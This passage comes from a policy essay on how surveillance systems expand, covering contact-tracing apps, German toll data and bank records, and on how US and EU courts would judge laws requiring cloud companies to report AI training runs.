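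These limits seem to have held, though all the evidence comes from the government. The police asked for data only once, over a murder in May 2020, according to Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, and the Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) said they got nothing useful from it. By February 1, 2024, the government had deleted everything except the data from that case, which the police will keep indefinitely (MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024).

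Few people left TraceTogether over the broken promise. In May 2021 Balakrishnan reported in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* that 1,155 users, or 0.021% of the population aged over six, had asked to deregister. The low number is weak evidence of trust, because Singapore was then making the app or an equivalent token compulsory at many public places.

#### Luca and the police in Mainz

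Luca was a private app used in Germany to record visits to restaurants and other venues. From the start, the law allowed officials to use visitors' details only to trace infections. Luca also encrypted the details so that reading them required both the venue's key and the health office's.

In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses. According to the makers of Luca, a contact-tracing app, the local health office simulated an infection so that the restaurant would release its records. The police then contacted 21 guests. Prosecutors later apologised and accepted that they had lacked a sufficient legal basis.

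The encryption worked as its designers intended, but both key holders cooperated with the request. No judge reviewed it, and the health office had little reason to resist colleagues investigating a death. The split keys used by SecureDNA and the Clipper chip would fail in the same way if their holders cooperated.

#### The Apple–Google design

Germany's official app, the Corona-Warn-App, used a system that Apple and Google released in May 2020. It works like this:

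1. Each phone creates a new random key every day and stores it.
2. From that key the phone calculates a short identifier, which it broadcasts by Bluetooth and replaces every 10 to 20 minutes.
3. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive for 14 days.
4. Someone who tests positive can choose to upload their recent daily keys to a server.
5. Every other phone downloads those keys, recalculates the identifiers and compares them with the ones it has stored. If it finds a long enough contact at close range, it warns its owner.

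A patient's phone uses a new identifier every ten minutes, so 14 days of keys produce 2,016 identifiers to compare. The server never receives a list of who met whom, so the police can't get one from it. They could seize a phone, but they would find mostly random numbers from strangers' phones.

Because of this privacy, health authorities didn't know whom the app had warned, so they couldn't telephone those people, check that they were staying at home or work out where an outbreak had started. It was also hard to measure how well the app worked. In Singapore, where officials could see contacts, TraceTogether and other digital tools cut the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half.

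Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app for England and Wales, which used the private design, still prevented between about 280,000 and 600,000 infections in its first three months, depending on the method of calculation. Nobody knows how many infections a centralised app would have prevented there.

The design also gave Apple and Google power over public health policy. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the English and Welsh app that would have asked infected users to upload a list of the venues they had visited. This stopped an expansion of the system, but it also meant that two companies overruled an elected government.

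### A ban that held

Germany has charged lorries for using its motorways since 2005, with a system that records where and when they travel. In 2003, before charging began, a local court let investigators request toll data. Parliament responded by prohibiting any use of the data outside the toll system and explicitly ruling out seizure under other laws. When prosecutors sought the data again in 2006, a court in Magdeburg refused.

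The ban also held in a much harder case. Between 2008 and 2013, a lorry driver fired more than 700 shots at other vehicles on German motorways. Toll records might have identified him quickly, but the police could not use them. They set up number-plate readers along the roads instead and arrested him in June 2013. The ban protected the toll data, but it slowed the investigation and led the police to build a second monitoring system.

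Lawmakers can also lift a ban. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the American census, and the Census Bureau then helped the government locate Japanese Americans.

### What made reuse likely

| System | What the police could demand | Main barrier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, 2020 | Contacts, linked to names | A minister's promise | The promise was false |
| TraceTogether, from 2021 | The same, for seven kinds of crime | A law that overrode police powers | No further requests reported |
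| Luca | Nothing lawfully, though names existed | A legal ban and two keys | The police got 21 guests' details |
| Apple–Google system | No central list of contacts | The list did not exist | Nothing central to hand over |
| German truck toll | Nothing lawfully, though records existed | A ban that included seizure | Police did without the data |

These cases are famous because something went wrong or because a ban survived a dramatic crime. Journalists seldom report that the police left a database alone, and officials who misuse one try to hide it. The cases therefore don't show how often monitoring spreads. The 90% chance of a private design surviving, used in the calculation near the beginning, was an assumption, and these cases don't provide a better estimate.

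These cases help show when expansion is likely. In Singapore and Mainz, somebody held records that named people, and the police wanted those records to investigate a serious crime. A promise did not protect records from a general power to collect evidence. A specific law worked better, especially where a judge had to decide, but the officials holding the data in Mainz ignored it. The most reliable protection was not to create the central record, though this also meant losing the most information.

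By this standard, a location check on AI chips that records only a pass or fail would be fairly safe, while the Commerce Department's proposed record of chips and their users would be riskier. Congress could bar other agencies from demanding that record, much as Germany did with its toll data.

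## How American and European courts weigh monitoring

Legislatures can limit how officials use a database, as Germany's did with its toll records, but courts can strike down the monitoring itself. To do so, they need a legal test for whether the monitoring is intolerable. American judges mainly ask whether the government has carried out a search, because the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Judges at the EU's Court of Justice ask whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The American approach gives much less protection to usage data, which most proposals for monitoring AI would collect.

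### Records that a company holds

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the duty to report cash transactions above $10,000. The majority reasoned that a bank takes part in its customers' transactions, already has much of the information and, as a company, has no unqualified right to secrecy. The reports also covered a limited set of facts about unusually large transactions.

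The customers who had joined the lawsuit lost for a different reason. None had said they dealt in such large sums of cash, so the judges refused to consider whether the reports violated customers' rights. The judges also considered only the existing regulations, not what else the Treasury might demand under its very broad powers. This is a serious obstacle to raising the surveillance objection in an American court as a prediction about future rules, because a judge could agree that a compute-reporting rule might expand and still uphold the present version.

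Two members of the majority, whose votes were needed to form it, warned that a significant extension would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions reveal a person's "activities, associations, and beliefs". But much of the later extension came through inflation, so there was no new regulation to challenge.

The Court also upheld banks' duty to keep copies of cheques, since investigators would still need a subpoena or other legal process to see them. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it held that a customer has no Fourth Amendment right to resist such a subpoena, because he took the risk that the bank would pass on what he told it. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. According to Tax Notes' summary of the ruling, it made no difference that the law had required the bank to keep the records. Justice Thurgood Marshall had predicted in 1974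 that the Court would reject customers' claims as premature at first and later as too late. Congress restored some protection in 1978 with a law that usually gives bank customers notice of a federal agency's request for their records and a chance to object.

The company holding the records has rights of its own. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of details such as guests' names and how they paid, and to show it to police on demand. A hotel keeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral person review a demand before being punished for refusing it. The ruling left the duty to keep the register in place. A cloud company could cite *Patel* if officials demanded to look through its customer records on the spot,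 but a regular report of specified facts is much closer to what the Court allowed in *Shultz*.

### Phone locations and the ruling of June 2026

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, because they reveal a great deal about a person's life and anyone who carries a phone can hardly avoid creating them. The Court left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

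In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that police had conducted a search when they obtained phone location data from Google. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police got a warrant requiring Google to find every phone that had been within 150 metres. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. The majority held that the length of time made no difference, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant had made the search reasonable.

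The most important part of the ruling for cloud computing is the majority's comparison of location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. A customer's training data and model weights fit that description well. The government will now find it harder to argue that customers give up their rights to this content by renting a server. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have asked whether the data were Chatrie's property. That test might suit AI developers even better, since cloud contracts generally leave customers in control of their content.

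The Supreme Court did not overrule *Miller*, however, and a bill for computing is much more like a bank record than a record of someone's movements. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito complained that nobody could now tell where the limit was, and asked whether police would need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases or Google searches. Fallon, a lawyer who has written about the case, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had held that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches. The Supreme Court's ruling also has little bearing on tracking AI chips, because the location of a chip in a data centre doesn't reveal a person's movements.

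By the time the Court ruled, Google could no longer answer such warrants because it had moved location histories from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025. This left no central record to hand over, as with the Apple–Google contact-tracing system.

### How American law might apply to compute monitoring

In her analysis of compute monitoring, Lu concludes that a government could probably require reports on the amount and timing of computing. She argues that forcing a cloud company to open encrypted customer data might be an unreasonable search, and that forcing it to build the tools to do so might violate its freedom of speech. *Chatrie* came after her analysis and strengthens her argument about customers' content.

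#### When a cloud company acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If a cloud company examines a customer's files for its own reasons and reports what it finds, the Amendment doesn't apply to that examination. If the company examines them mainly to help the government, it may become the government's agent, and the Amendment then applies as if an official had looked.

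The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for when a company's search counts as a government search. Some appeals courts ask whether officials knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help them. Others ask whether the government compelled the search, whether the company cooperated with officials, or whether it was doing a job that belongs to the state.

Most of the recent cases concern scanning for child abuse images. American law requires companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In 2020 an appeals court therefore held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it scanned a customer's files. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have passed the same test, because it required cloud companies to report only the training runs they knew about. If a law instead made companies inspect training data,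 they would have trouble claiming a business reason for doing so, since none of the big three cloud companies is publicly known to inspect it now.

Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software flagged but no employee opened. Courts that require a warrant reason that the police would see more than the company had seen. A cloud company whose software flagged a training run would face the same uncertainty. If its employees examined the customer's data first, the government could rely on their findings more safely, although the company would still need its own reasons for looking. The law therefore gives companies some incentive to have people read customers' data, which privacy-preserving designs are meant to avoid.

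#### Whether encryption protects the customer

Inspecting the data is a search only if the customer had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that encrypting data supports such an expectation, much as locking a briefcase does. One lower court has compared encrypted files to objects in opaque containers, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in the Fourth Amendment, argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or a foreign language, which the Amendment has not traditionally protected. Unlike a lock, encryption only stops police from understanding a document they already have. His critics reply that anyone can learn a foreign language, but no amount of study will reveal a modern encryption key. Lu adds that in its later rulings on phones, the Court paid much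 more attention to how people actually use technology.

Kerr's argument is about whether police who have lawfully obtained encrypted data need further permission to decrypt it. The critics are right that encryption is harder to overcome, but the argument doesn't depend on difficulty. If a rule made cloud companies hand over customers' files, the government would first have to justify taking the files. After *Chatrie*, customers have a good argument against that even if they never encrypted anything, so the dispute over encryption matters less than it did.

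Customers can also lose their protection by consenting to a search, and courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms of service counts as consent. Lu found no statement in Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's terms that the companies will monitor customers' content for the police. Kerr argues that terms of service should not settle whether customers consented. If they did, a government could get around much of the Fourth Amendment by persuading these three companies to change their terms.

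#### Reports and decryption tools as speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so companies sometimes challenge reporting duties as compelled speech. Courts are lenient when the required statement is "purely factual", uncontroversial and not too burdensome to produce. A report that a customer used 10,000 chips for 60 days should easily qualify.

A company would have a stronger case against a rule that made it report whether a model could help with cyberattacks. The company would have to judge what the model can do and which uses are malicious, and it may be unable to see the model. Lu expects courts to examine such a duty more strictly. A legislature could avoid the problem by setting a numerical threshold, so that the company reported a number and officials decided what it meant.

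Lu goes further, arguing that forcing a company to write decryption software is probably compelled speech. Courts have treated some computer code as expression, and a company that promises its customers privacy would have to write code that contradicts the promise. The government would then need a narrowly drawn law, and one that opened everyone's data to find a few dangerous models would be far too broad. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so no court fully resolved the question.

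The free-speech argument is the weaker half of Lu's case. The best-known ruling that code is speech was later withdrawn, and both that case and the other main one concerned academics who wanted to publish encryption programs. Few people would see a hidden decryption tool as a statement of Amazon's views on privacy. A 1994 law, still in force, requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with legal authority can tap calls. Customers' Fourth Amendment rights are a firmer basis for resisting access to their data.

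### Necessity and proportionality in the European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data, and allows laws to restrict these rights only when necessary and proportionate. The Court of Justice asks whether the law has a legitimate aim, whether the monitoring helps to achieve it, and whether something less intrusive would work. It then weighs the benefit against the intrusion and looks for safeguards against misuse. Storing someone's data counts as a restriction even if no official reads it, whereas the American judges in *Shultz* held that requiring banks to keep records was not a search.

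In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU law requiring telephone and internet companies to keep records of practically everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. The judges accepted that keeping these records could help solve serious crimes, but objected that the law covered people with no connection to any crime and didn't require a court or other independent body to approve access. They also thought the law was likely to make people feel constantly watched. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in 1979 that the numbers a person dials on a landline have no Fourth Amendment protection.

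In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court set out what European governments may do instead. To fight serious crime, they can make companies keep data on particular groups of people or places, chosen on objective grounds. If a country faces a genuine and serious threat to national security, whether present or foreseeable, it can order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited period, subject to independent review. Governments can also make companies keep basic identity details for all their users, because a name and address reveal little about what someone has been doing. The Court was stricter about records of the internet addresses people connect from, although in 2024 it allowed wider use of these if companies keep them separate from other data.

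The exception for threats can last a long time. France's highest administrative court accepted in 2021 that the country faced a sufficient threat, and the government has repeatedly renewed its order since. Officials who regarded advanced AI as a continuing threat to national security might justify general monitoring in the same way, so the protection depends heavily on how closely judges examine each renewal.

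In a ruling on airline passenger records in June 2022, the Court let governments keep collecting data about everyone who flies into or out of the EU, but only to fight terrorism and serious crimes connected with air travel. For flights within the EU, they have to select particular routes or airports unless there is a terrorist threat. After six months, they can't keep the records of passengers who show no sign of involvement in such crimes. A person also has to check every automated match before officials act on it. The judges noted that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false alarms. They also ruled out software that changes its own criteria as it learns, a restriction that could be a problem for some systems meant to recognise AI training.

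Most of these protections are for people rather than companies. In a 2010 case about farm subsidies, the Court held that a company can claim the Charter's data-protection rights only if its official name identifies a person. An AI company would have to rely more on its trade secrets and its freedom to do business, which the Court usually gives lawmakers more discretion to restrict.

### One reporting rule in three forms

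Suppose that a law makes cloud companies report every training run above 10²⁶ operations. In its mildest form, the report gives only the number of operations, the number of chips and the dates. A stronger version adds the customer's name, owners and payment details. The most intrusive version adds the training data, code and model weights. The likely results are:

| Contents of the report | United States | European Union |
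|---|---|---|
| Usage totals | Very likely lawful | Very likely lawful |
| Usage totals and customer identity | Probably lawful | Probably lawful if limited to large customers |
| Usage totals, identity and training content | Probably a search, needing a warrant or similar safeguard | Lawful only if milder checks would fail and access has strong safeguards |

Even if the names were left out, officials could often guess who was responsible, because so few organisations can afford such a run. But those organisations are large companies, so neither court would be likely to see a serious threat to anyone's private life.

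American and European courts would probably rule differently if the government lowered the threshold. Under *Miller*, the records of a million small customers have no more protection than those of ten large ones. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* might protect customers if the reports included connection logs detailed enough to trace people's movements. A lower threshold would cover many people with no connection to the danger, which the court treated as a central fault of the law in *Digital Rights Ireland*. European judges would therefore have a direct way to stop this kind of expansion, while American customers would depend more on statutes such as the one protecting cloud subscribers' records.

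Neither system bans the inspection of training content outright. The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, and a regulator may be able to get an administrative warrant without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, as with routine chemical inspections. The government might also argue that AI is a "closely regulated" industry, which inspectors can sometimes visit without a warrant. In *Patel*, however, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard.

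Privacy-preserving designs would matter more in European courts than in American ones. If a privacy-preserving program could check training runs, a European government would have to explain why inspectors needed access to the data itself. American courts have repeatedly said that a reasonable search need not be the least intrusive one available, so the availability of a less intrusive method wouldn't automatically make a more intrusive one unlawful.

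In America, the program might also have the advantage of not counting as a search if it revealed only illegal training. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that using a drug-sniffing dog at a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because the dog could reveal only something illegal. But the dog stayed outside the car, whereas the program would have to read the customer's data, and *Chatrie* repeats an older principle that a search is still a search however little the police learn. The Court of Justice treats automated analysis as a restriction on privacy in its own right, although such analysis would be easier to justify than giving inspectors the data.

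The reports that are easiest to defend in court may also be poor evidence of danger, because a harmless model and a dangerous one of the same size can look identical in usage data. Lu points out that an attacker can tamper with a model in ways that computing records don't show, and that some harmful models need little compute. Policymakers therefore have to choose between measuring what is easy to measure and measuring what is most closely tied to the risk. Lu hopes that privacy-preserving designs will make this choice easier, but the chip-based tools she describes would still report only usage data, namely how much computing took place and where.
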